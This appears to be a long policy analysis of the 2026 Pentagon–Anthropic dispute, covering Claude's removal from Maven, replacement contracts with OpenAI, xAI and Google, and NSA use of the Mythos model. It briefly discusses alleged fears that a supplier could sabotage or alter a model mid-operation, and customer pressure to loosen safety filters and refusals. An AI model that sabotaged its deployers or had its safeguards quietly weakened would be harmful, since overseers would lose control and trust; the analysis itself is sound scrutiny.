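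Both could be right. The official did not say which network the new Gemini ran on, and Gemini had been on the unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, since its launch. Updating a model on a platform that has already passed security review is much easier than adding a new supplier. ChatGPT and Grok, which were new to the portal, took more than eight months. The four-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to replace a supplier, though it is encouraging if the Pentagon wants to keep several suppliers' models up to date.

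### Retraining the users

DIGIT, repeating a Reuters report, said some Pentagon staff were reluctant to use alternatives because they thought Claude was better, and one expected the replacement to take months. Power users had the most to lose because they had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

By late May the official running the tests was more positive and said the power users had resisted less than the Pentagon expected. In September, Emil Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", Vincent reported.

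Michael had been the Pentagon's chief negotiator against Anthropic, so he was unlikely to report that soldiers missed Claude. His comparison also favoured ChatGPT, because he was talking about newer versions of it, while the Claude that Maven's users remembered was probably at least several months old. Still, he was describing the reactions of people who had used both, and AI improves quickly enough that the newer model may have been better. Users who like a new model can also learn it faster, though they may check its answers less carefully.

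### Civilian agencies, the war in Iran and contractors

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days of President Trump's order. An office that uses a model to draft letters can close its accounts and tell staff to use something else, with little disruption beyond some complaints. It can switch back almost as quickly. The California court suspended the president's order on 26 March, and by late May other parts of the government were using Anthropic's models again.

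The military kept using Claude against Iran because it could not easily remove the model from Maven. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told CBS News in March that American forces were processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. Replacing Claude while working at that pace would have been a serious risk, because analysts would have had to learn a new model's mistakes while aircraft waited for targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) conclude in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the campaign put AI "at the heart of American warfighting".

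On 25 May, almost three months after Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk, Bloomberg still described the military as heavily reliant on Claude for its Iran operations. On 10 September, Michael said that the Maven work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Palantir and the Pentagon finished between late May and early July, roughly three to four and a half months after Hegseth's announcement. This estimate rests on only two press reports, but it is probably the best available figure for how long it takes to change the AI model in a large military system during a war.

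Contractors' work was less urgent than Central Command's, but they were much less certain about what to do. Microsoft concluded early on that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Lockheed Martin told the New York Times that it expected "minimal impacts", because no part of its work relied on a single language model. Lockheed had good reason to reassure the Pentagon, its biggest customer. But if the statement is accurate, the ban disrupted its work little because Lockheed, unlike the Pentagon, had avoided depending on one model.

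The Air Force was slow to pass the instructions down. It issued its own removal order on 21 May, seven weeks after a second memo from Davies. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which funds and manages much of the service's science, formally notified its contractors on 9 July. It asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove the products by 1 September. Some contractors had apparently heard earlier, but any that first learned of the order on 9 July had 54 days to comply, less than a third of the 180 days Davies had allowed.

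About a month later the Air Force told contractors to "stand by", so for the time being they did not have to remove Anthropic products that connected to its networks. It warned that this could change again depending on the lawsuits. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and the department's overall removal order absolute. No court had forced the pause, since the final California judgment was still about two weeks away. Officials may have wanted to avoid paying for work that a judge might soon make them undo, a risk that Breaking Defense had pointed out in July.

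A contractor that obeyed promptly could therefore have spent the summer removing software that it was then allowed to keep, leaving it worse off than one that did nothing, at least until the appeals court ruled. This gives suppliers a reason to delay the next time the government orders a removal, which would be especially harmful if the product really had been sabotaged.

### When the 180 days ran out

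The deadline moved at least twice, as the dates reported by Breaking Defense show.

| Who set the deadline | Date set | Deadline | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, in his post | 27 February | 27 August | Davies set a later date |
| Davies, in her first memo | 6 March | 2 September | Davies started the count again |
| Davies, in her second memo | 2 April | 29 September | The Pentagon reportedly stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October |
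| Air Force Research Laboratory, for its contractors | 9 July | 1 September | The Air Force told contractors to wait |

Davies's two memos were almost identical, but in the second she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon did not explain the change. The most likely reason is that Judge Lin had issued an injunction a week earlier, and an order to stop using a product was easier to defend than one that also repeated the disputed finding. If that is why Davies rewrote the memo, the injunction gave units another 27 days but did not stop the removal.

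The final judgment in August did not stop the removal either, because Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the government's victory in the other case on 25 September, four days before the last deadline. The Air Force had tied its pause to the litigation, so it now had grounds to revive the order to contractors. In October, 17 former officials from both parties urged the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

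Officials gave different figures for how much of the move they had completed. In mid-August they told the New York Times that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude's government version had switched. On 10 September Michael put the figure for classified systems at about 90% and expected to finish by the end of the month. The share probably did not fall between the two dates, so the officials may have been counting different things, such as systems versus workloads, or the August figure may have been optimistic. Michael's figure is more believable because he had an incentive to give a higher one.

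The removal seems to have finished roughly on time, judged by the last of the deadlines. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report published on 5 October, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and that Maven's intelligence analysis had moved to other models. The report came about seven months after Hegseth set a six-month deadline, which is fast by the standards of Pentagon software.

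The number of exemptions Davies granted is not publicly known. Turner had expected "a flurry of waiver requests", and the later deadline and the Air Force's pause would have made many of them unnecessary. But one part of the Pentagon was still using an Anthropic model in August, with officials' permission.

### Mythos and the National Security Agency

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. It can help attackers break into networks as well as help defenders repair them, so Anthropic at first gave it only to a select group of organisations. Within days the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

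On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the preview version of Mythos. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect military networks. The report came 44 days after Davies signed an order declaring Anthropic's AI an unacceptable risk on all of the department's systems and networks.

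Civilian agencies waited longer. According to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, was not among the more than 40 organisations that had Mythos in April. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency got full access in June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that other agencies wanted the model too, but their technology leaders said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use it.

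In June the government barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had built Mythos, from using Anthropic's newest models. It lifted the ban two weeks later without explaining why. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed its limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Michael had spent months warning that Anthropic might cut the military off in the middle of an operation, but this interruption came from the White House.

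By August officials described the NSA's work with Mythos as "experimental". The agency was using it to test the military's own defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It was also measuring how well the model could break into heavily protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government told the New York Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon still forbade using Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code.

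The administration's disagreement became public in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company was "back on the right side". *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that Michael replied on social media the next day that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defence industry. Michael was legally right, because the designation was still in force while the D.C. Circuit reviewed it. Lutnick spoke for a different department, which had reportedly been testing Mythos since April.

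#### Was the risk finding sincere?

Critics of the Pentagon can argue that officials who feared sabotage would never have let the NSA use Mythos. A model that searches military networks for weaknesses produces, in effect, a list of ways to break into them. If Anthropic might hide something harmful in its software, this is one of the riskiest ways to use it. The company's defenders can also point to Lutnick's reason for trusting it: "They've done what we asked." He was describing a company that had become more cooperative, and did not say whether its software had become safer.

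Michael's remarks add to the doubt. When a New York Times reporter asked him in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favor, he answered, "not at the Department of War." A technical danger usually has a remedy, such as an inspection or a change in how the supplier delivers updates. If the problem was only Anthropic's contract terms, the company could have dropped them.

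The Pentagon's defenders can reply that risk depends on the job. An analyst has little time during a battle to check whether a summary has left something out, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. An NSA specialist who gets a report of a software flaw can try to reproduce the flaw before anyone acts on the report, and a refusal by Mythos would only stop the experiment. A government could reasonably exclude a supplier from its targeting software and still let experts test that supplier's best cyber tool under supervision, especially if foreign rivals may soon have something similar.

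Davies's memo, written before Mythos was announced, allowed exemptions for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative. Mythos in April seems to fit that test well. Michael predicted in May that rival labs would deliver "similar capabilities" every month or two. If he was right, the NSA would not have needed an exemption for long, but it was still using Mythos in August.

This justification is sound as far as it goes. The Pentagon was in effect separating supervised experiments from routine operations, and the ban on writing code fits that policy because a hidden flaw in a program can go unnoticed for years. But "cyber defence" understates what the NSA was doing, since looking for ways into Chinese and Iranian networks is offensive work, or at least preparation for it.

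Whether the finding was sincere depends on which danger the Pentagon had in mind. Officials may have feared that a model trained to refuse some tasks would be unreliable in combat, which is close to the reasoning the D.C. Circuit accepted. In that case, they could exclude Claude from Maven and use Mythos at the NSA without contradicting themselves. But if they believed Michael's claim that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product, it was reckless to let that product search the Pentagon's networks for weaknesses. It seems more likely that they did not take the sabotage claim very seriously.

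## The classified contracts of OpenAI, xAI and Google

The Pentagon began lining up replacements for Claude before it broke with Anthropic. By 23 February 2026, four days before the deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February, within hours of the break, and Google followed in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including these three.

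All three labs accepted some version of the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had refused. The public parts of their contracts still differ a good deal.

### What each lab accepted

#### xAI

The least is known about xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard. xAI did not respond to Axios' questions, and no limits set by xAI are public. It may have negotiated some privately, but it would have had an obvious reason to advertise any concessions that week.

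#### OpenAI

On 23 February a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal", although the Pentagon had reopened the talks with new urgency. They reached a deal on 27 February. The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract, along with three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

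The published clauses are narrower than the red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Similarly, the contract reserves high-stakes decisions for humans only when those rules already do. On surveillance, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the Fourth Amendment and several intelligence laws.

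That surveillance clause left a gap Dario Amodei had warned about, because the government can lawfully buy data about Americans without a warrant. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to close it. The contract now bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

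This was a real concession. Buying location records is legal, so a promise not to track Americans with them goes beyond a promise to obey the law. The new language opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only unlawful surveillance. But that reading would leave the specific mention of bought data with almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make words pointless. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger weakness, because an analyst searching a large purchased dataset for foreign agents will also turn up records about Americans and could say that this was not deliberate.

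#### Google

Google confirmed its agreement on 28 April. According to The Next Web, it covers "any lawful government purpose" and gives the Pentagon access to Gemini on classified networks through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The contract says the system is "not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance. The same language covers autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Tom's Hardware reported that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

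Google spoke warmly about its Pentagon deal in public, but the contract itself is not very informative. The company said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

#### The agreements of 1 May

The War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that the eight companies would deploy their products on its secret and top secret networks "for lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) used the phrase "for lawful use" in its own announcement. Neither document mentions surveillance or autonomous weapons.

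Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing else about the contracts. Her questions cover much of what was still secret in July. She asked what the full terms were, whether they were the same for all eight companies, and whether OpenAI's contract still used the language OpenAI had published in February. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms that it had refused to offer Anthropic. If it had, this would support Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon was punishing it, because a buyer that needs unrestricted use should need it from every supplier.

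The Intercept also sued under the Freedom of Information Act for older documents about the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the three labs' terms with those Anthropic had before the break. OpenAI's column relies on what the company published between 28 February and 2 March, and Google's on press reports.

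| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Military uses within Anthropic's usage policy | "All lawful purposes" | "All lawful use" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Stated limits | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with bought data; no independent control of weapons, or high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human | None published | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
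| What the limits rest on | The contract | The contract for surveillance; law and Pentagon policy for weapons and high-stakes decisions | Existing law, as far as is known | Contract wording that may not be binding, and existing law |
| Technical safeguards | Trained refusals, plus risk scores that cannot block a prompt | Trained refusals, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and cleared OpenAI staff | Not published | Filters and settings that Google must help change on request |
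| Where the model runs | An isolated Amazon cloud, mostly through Palantir | In the cloud only | Classified systems; host not published | Classified networks, through an API |
| Who can change the terms | Both parties together | Both parties together, though the Pentagon can rewrite policies that the contract refers to | Not published | Both parties together, though the government can ask for different safety settings |

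### Limits that move with the law

Suppose the Pentagon rewrites its policy on autonomous weapons so that a computer may choose and attack human targets inside a declared combat zone. A contract that requires human control "where Department policy requires it" would allow this as soon as the new policy took effect. A contract that refers to the policy as it stood on a certain date would keep the old requirements. A contract that bans lethal autonomous warfare, as Anthropic's did, would prohibit this regardless of the policy.

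OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence about testing. The sentence that restricts weapons refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date. Unless an unpublished clause settles the question, the Pentagon would have a decent argument that the limit changes whenever it changes its own policy.

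Even if OpenAI is right about the date, freezing the rules would also limit the Pentagon less than it seems to, because the contract would preserve a standard that the Pentagon interprets for itself. Warren points out that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

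Tying limits to the law has some advantages. Officers are already trained on the law and on Pentagon directives, so they don't have to learn a separate code for each supplier. If Congress tightened the rules, the contract's limits would tighten too. This approach also keeps decisions about war with elected officials, which was the best part of the government's case against Anthropic. But a lab that accepts such a limit isn't really setting one, because it has promised not to object to anything the government decides to permit.

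### Limits built into the service

OpenAI defends its agreement more by pointing to its control of the system than to the contract's wording. The company runs a "safety stack", software around the model that includes classifiers, which are smaller programs that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI can update these classifiers itself, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved in the work. It argues that this control makes its red lines easier to enforce than Anthropic's, and claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use.

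This argument is strong on enforcement. Anthropic could not see or block prompts on classified networks, so it depended on the customer's honesty. A supplier that runs its own filters can stop some violations and might notice others. Its cleared staff may also hear about a worrying use before any lawyer does.

OpenAI is less convincing about weapons. It argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on an "edge device", a computer in or near the weapon. A drone that loses its radio link would need one, but a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to an aircraft that is still connected.

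Filters also can't easily detect the purpose of a request. A request to match phone locations to names looks much the same whether the people are foreign soldiers or American protesters. To distinguish the two, the classifier would need information about where the data came from and how the analyst planned to use the answer, which the analyst has no obligation to enter. Contract terms can take account of purpose, but someone has to enforce them, so filters and contract terms each cover some of the other's weaknesses.

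Technical safeguards last only as long as the customer tolerates them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites government records showing that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the phrase did not appear in the final signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). The request isn't sinister in itself, since an analyst needs a model that will process text about bombs. But a customer that asks for fewer refusals during negotiations will probably ask again later.

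Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation, which it had no means of doing. OpenAI says it can change its filters while the Pentagon is using the model. That ability is hard to reconcile with President Trump's later memorandum, issued in June, against unapproved changes by suppliers. OpenAI also seems more exposed than Anthropic was under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate", unless OpenAI and the Pentagon have since changed the terms. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, which suggests that it cared less about technical control than about whether a supplier had agreed to "all lawful uses".

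### What critics object to

Anthropic had already said that "legalese" undid the safeguards in the Pentagon's draft for Claude. The same criticism applies fairly well to the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, which defers to Pentagon policy, but less well to the surveillance language of 2 March.

In response to Anthropic's worry about surveillance, OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. This is reassuring only if both sides mean the same thing by "mass domestic surveillance", and Anthropic was worried about bulk analysis that is legal. The revision two days later suggests that OpenAI also thought its first version needed work.

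Google attracted harsher criticism, some of it from inside the company. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). He is right about the wording. A contract can bind a customer with "shall not", but "should not" usually expresses a recommendation, and "not intended for" describes the product. Google must also adjust its filters on request, so it can't rely on them to enforce the limits instead.

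A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Google may be sincere, but it would have trouble acting on this commitment if the Pentagon disagreed about what counts as appropriate oversight.

OpenAI could at least end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But it would first have to discover the breach, and then it would risk the kind of penalty Anthropic received. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's successors would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation, and that warning applies most directly to this situation.

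### Did the Pentagon become less dependent?

The Pentagon presented its May agreements with eight companies as protection against "vendor lock", but not all eight provide a usable model. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) separates the companies that supply models (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia) from Amazon and Microsoft, which supply infrastructure. Oracle's agreement is for its cloud. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July.

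Of the eight companies, only OpenAI and xAI are clearly known to have models in classified use. Maven's users had tried ChatGPT and Grok by September, according to Michael. Google is probably a third, since Axios reported in April that the Pentagon could now use Gemini in classified settings. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) named Google and OpenAI as Claude's replacements. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from all three labs, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

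Most staff did not yet have access to frontier models on classified networks. James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said on 22 September that the Pentagon was "going to proliferate" the models on its secret and top secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

Concentration on classified networks therefore fell but remained high. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index was at or near 10,000 when Claude did almost all the work. It would be 5,000 with two equal suppliers and 3,333 with three. If ChatGPT had 70% of the work and the other two had 15% each, the index would be 4,900 + 225 + 225 = 5,350, higher than with two equal suppliers. The Pentagon has not published the real shares, but any split among three suppliers is far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

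#### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon relied on a single lab for its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, for months after it had learned the danger of doing so. Gemini was the portal's only model until 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported, and by then most users had learned to use the portal with Gemini.

The portal grew quickly at first. It passed one million users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and had 1.3 million by 1 May. In September Mazol still cited July's figure of 1.7 million, out of about 3 million personnel, and said roughly 500,000 of them used AI almost daily. He said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the second Trump administration, mostly through models the military had built itself.

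Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly number higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal. Both can't be right if they count the same thing. Mazol's number may have been old, or the weekly count may include people more than once. The figure of 500,000 regular users is more useful for judging dependence, because losing the portal would hardly affect someone who had tried it only once.

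#### Shared clouds and scarce computing power

heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported in March that the US government was beginning to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, which had also hosted Claude. OpenAI can also reach classified users through Microsoft, and Google has its own cloud. The company hosting Grok on classified networks is not publicly known.

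An Amazon outage might therefore cut off one route to OpenAI but leave another. Maven is more exposed because users reach every model there through Palantir's software. If that software failed, they would lose access to all the models, however many labs had signed contracts.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, worries about a shortage of computing power that would affect all the labs at once. He told the September conference that putting AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and that both the Pentagon and industry lack enough of it. He wants staff to match the size of the model to the task, which would save money and might also let the Pentagon use a wider range of suppliers for simple work.

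### If a rival will sign anyway

The events of 27 February look like a clear example of what might be called the replacement argument. A lab refuses a contract because it objects to a use, a competitor signs within hours, and the government gets what it wanted. The first lab loses the income and its influence over the customer, and the new supplier may care less about the problem. OpenAI gave a version of this argument when it said it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs and create a path for others to work with the department.

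The argument holds only if the rival's model is as good, arrives without delay, and comes on terms that the refusal did not affect. None of these conditions fully held in 2026.

#### Quality and delay

The replacements were probably worse at first. In February, officials did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT. Even allowing for his bias, this suggests that any gap had narrowed a lot by then.

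Supplying a model also took longer than signing a contract. Maven's move alone took roughly three to four and a half months. To see the effect of such a delay, suppose a lab expects a contract to last 24 months and thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will replace it, which would take six months. Its refusal would prevent the disputed use for six months if it is replaced and for all 24 if it is not. The average is (0.1 × 24) + (0.9 × 6) = 7.8 months, or about a third of the contract.

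This is a considerable effect, but the real one was probably smaller. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the change, so it never lost the uses Anthropic allowed. Only uses that the contract for Claude prohibited could have been delayed. There is no public evidence that the lack of a model was holding up a Pentagon surveillance programme or autonomous weapon, and Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its terms anyway.

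#### The effect on rivals' terms

Anthropic's refusal may have mattered most through its effect on OpenAI's contract. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei drew public attention to the government's purchases of Americans' data. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause about such purchases. OpenAI said the change made its principles clearer and did not credit Anthropic, but the timing makes it likely that the dispute helped. The Pentagon also badly needed a capable replacement that weekend, which gave OpenAI a strong negotiating position.

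Google's contract suggests that the advantage did not last. By late April the Pentagon had signed both xAI and OpenAI, so it could wait for a third lab. Google also knew what had happened to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that Google could argue that refusing the term carried "significant legal and business risks". Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's, particularly on who controls the filters. But Google may have wanted less, so the weaker terms don't prove that its bargaining position was worse.

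When one lab refuses, the government may have to concede more to get the next lab to agree, but each lab that signs makes it easier for the government to punish the next refusal. Warren cites a New York Times report that defence officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

The replacement argument also leaves out responsibility. A doctor has a reason to refuse to help with an interrogation even if the army can find another doctor. A lab may take the same view of a weapon it thinks will kill the wrong people. This justifies refusing to take part, but a company that says it refused in order to prevent the use still has to show that its refusal had that effect.

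### Joint red lines and employee pressure

OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's two red lines. If all three labs had insisted on them in February, the Pentagon would have been left with Grok, which its officials then doubted could replace Claude. It would probably have had to compromise or accept a worse model for some months.

There were good reasons for the labs not to take a joint position. xAI had already signed, so a joint position would not have covered every supplier. Each of the others could gain a large customer by signing first. Competitors who agree to refuse a customer's terms also risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motives are ethical. And the government would have had a stronger complaint than it had against Anthropic alone, because an elected government should worry more about three companies jointly setting rules for its army than about one company declining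 to sell.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. This was a safer way to coordinate because it avoided an agreement between competitors, and it would have given the labs a common minimum. Google's reported terms suggest that it either did not get that minimum or did not want it. The Pentagon also planned a working group where it could discuss privacy and new capabilities with the labs and cloud providers. Because the Pentagon is the customer and would convene the group, the labs are unlikely to organise a refusal there.

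Employees can press for limits without raising the same antitrust problem, and they have some power because good AI researchers are scarce. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse the classified deal. Google confirmed the deal the next day and later told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A similar protest in 2018 had led the company to pledge not to build AI for weapons. This time Google's main rivals had already signed, so it could argue to its staff that they would take its place if it refused.

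Internal objections may work better against a particular project than against general access to a model. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A review board can examine a drone swarm because its purpose is clear from the start. When the Pentagon has general access to Gemini on a classified network, it chooses the purpose later. The Next Web suggests that the distinction between selling access and building a weapon may then be meaningless.

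## Earlier withdrawals by Google and Microsoft from military customers

Two larger companies had ended some work for military customers before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In 2018, while Project Maven was still new, Google decided not to renew its contract for the project, which used AI to analyse drone video. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off services that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had used to store intercepted phone calls. By then the unit had already built a huge archive on Microsoft's cloud.

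### Google and Project Maven

Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017, and it was set to end in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google's image recognition software helped Pentagon staff find and identify targets in drone footage. Language models were added years later to what is now the Maven Smart System.

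Google executives played down the Maven contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The larger figure is a better guide to what Google gave up. Maven was also part of an attempt by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to break into government cloud computing. The Intercept also reported that Google had tried to conceal its role by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor.

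*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 employees had signed a letter of protest by April 2018. By June the letter had more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 people had resigned, according to Firstpost. The protesters said that the work broke Google's principle of doing no harm and that the technology was too immature for lethal situations. Executives replied that the military was using it for non-offensive tasks and that it would save lives. Both sides had a point, because software that identifies vehicles can help a pilot either avoid a school bus or hit a lorry.

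On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would finish the contract but not renew it. She reportedly said the backlash had been bad for the company (Android Authority, 2018).

Google could let its Maven contract expire, as any contractor can, so it needed no leverage over the Pentagon. Its employees had leverage over Google because it badly needed people with their skills. The Pentagon lost a strong developer but had nine months to find others. A new supplier would have had to train its own image-recognition models, so there was probably some delay, but analysts could still watch the footage themselves. Maven continued, and Palantir now builds the system that grew out of it.

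The Pentagon still chose Google for one of its four frontier AI agreements in 2025 and launched GenAI.mil with Gemini. Withdrawing from Maven therefore cost Google mainly the revenue it had hoped to earn from the project, plus any defence work it passed up while it remained wary of the field. Anthropic's position in 2026 was more awkward for the Pentagon, because Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier and keep its two limits, and the military already relied on its model.

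### The 2018 principles and their removal

After the protest, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms.

Google's weapons pledge was narrower than it sounded. Its executives had described Maven as non-offensive, so they could have argued that the pledge allowed it. Cloud storage and general-purpose language models would be even easier to defend under the pledge, since injuring people is not their main purpose. Google could also change the pledge on its own because it was a public statement, whereas changing a usage policy in a signed contract normally requires the customer's agreement.

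In 2021, with the pledge still in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. An investigation based partly on leaked Israeli documents, which The Wire republished, found that the contract bars both companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is very close to the "all lawful uses" term that Hegseth demanded five years later.

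Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and maintains that its acceptable use policy governs Nimbus. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google had made a public pledge on surveillance that it could not enforce against Israel.

On 4 February 2025, a few weeks into President Trump's second term, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). The pledge had lasted more than six years. In its new principles, Google promises due diligence to keep its work in line with what users want, social responsibility, and generally accepted norms of human rights and international law. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".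 *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, described the change as a broken promise.

Outsiders can check a company's conduct against a list of banned uses much more easily than against a promise of due diligence. Still, a company can reasonably prefer to judge each project on its merits, and Google did withdraw from the drone-swarm competition a year after dropping the pledge. Less than 15 months after the revision, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

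By 2026, Google's employees had much less influence. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter against that year's deal eventually drew about a thousand signatures, less than a quarter of the number on the Maven letter. A former employee who had resigned over Maven blamed layoffs, which she said make staff more cautious. She also said that after the 2018 protest Google closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, where staff had been able to organise.

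### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

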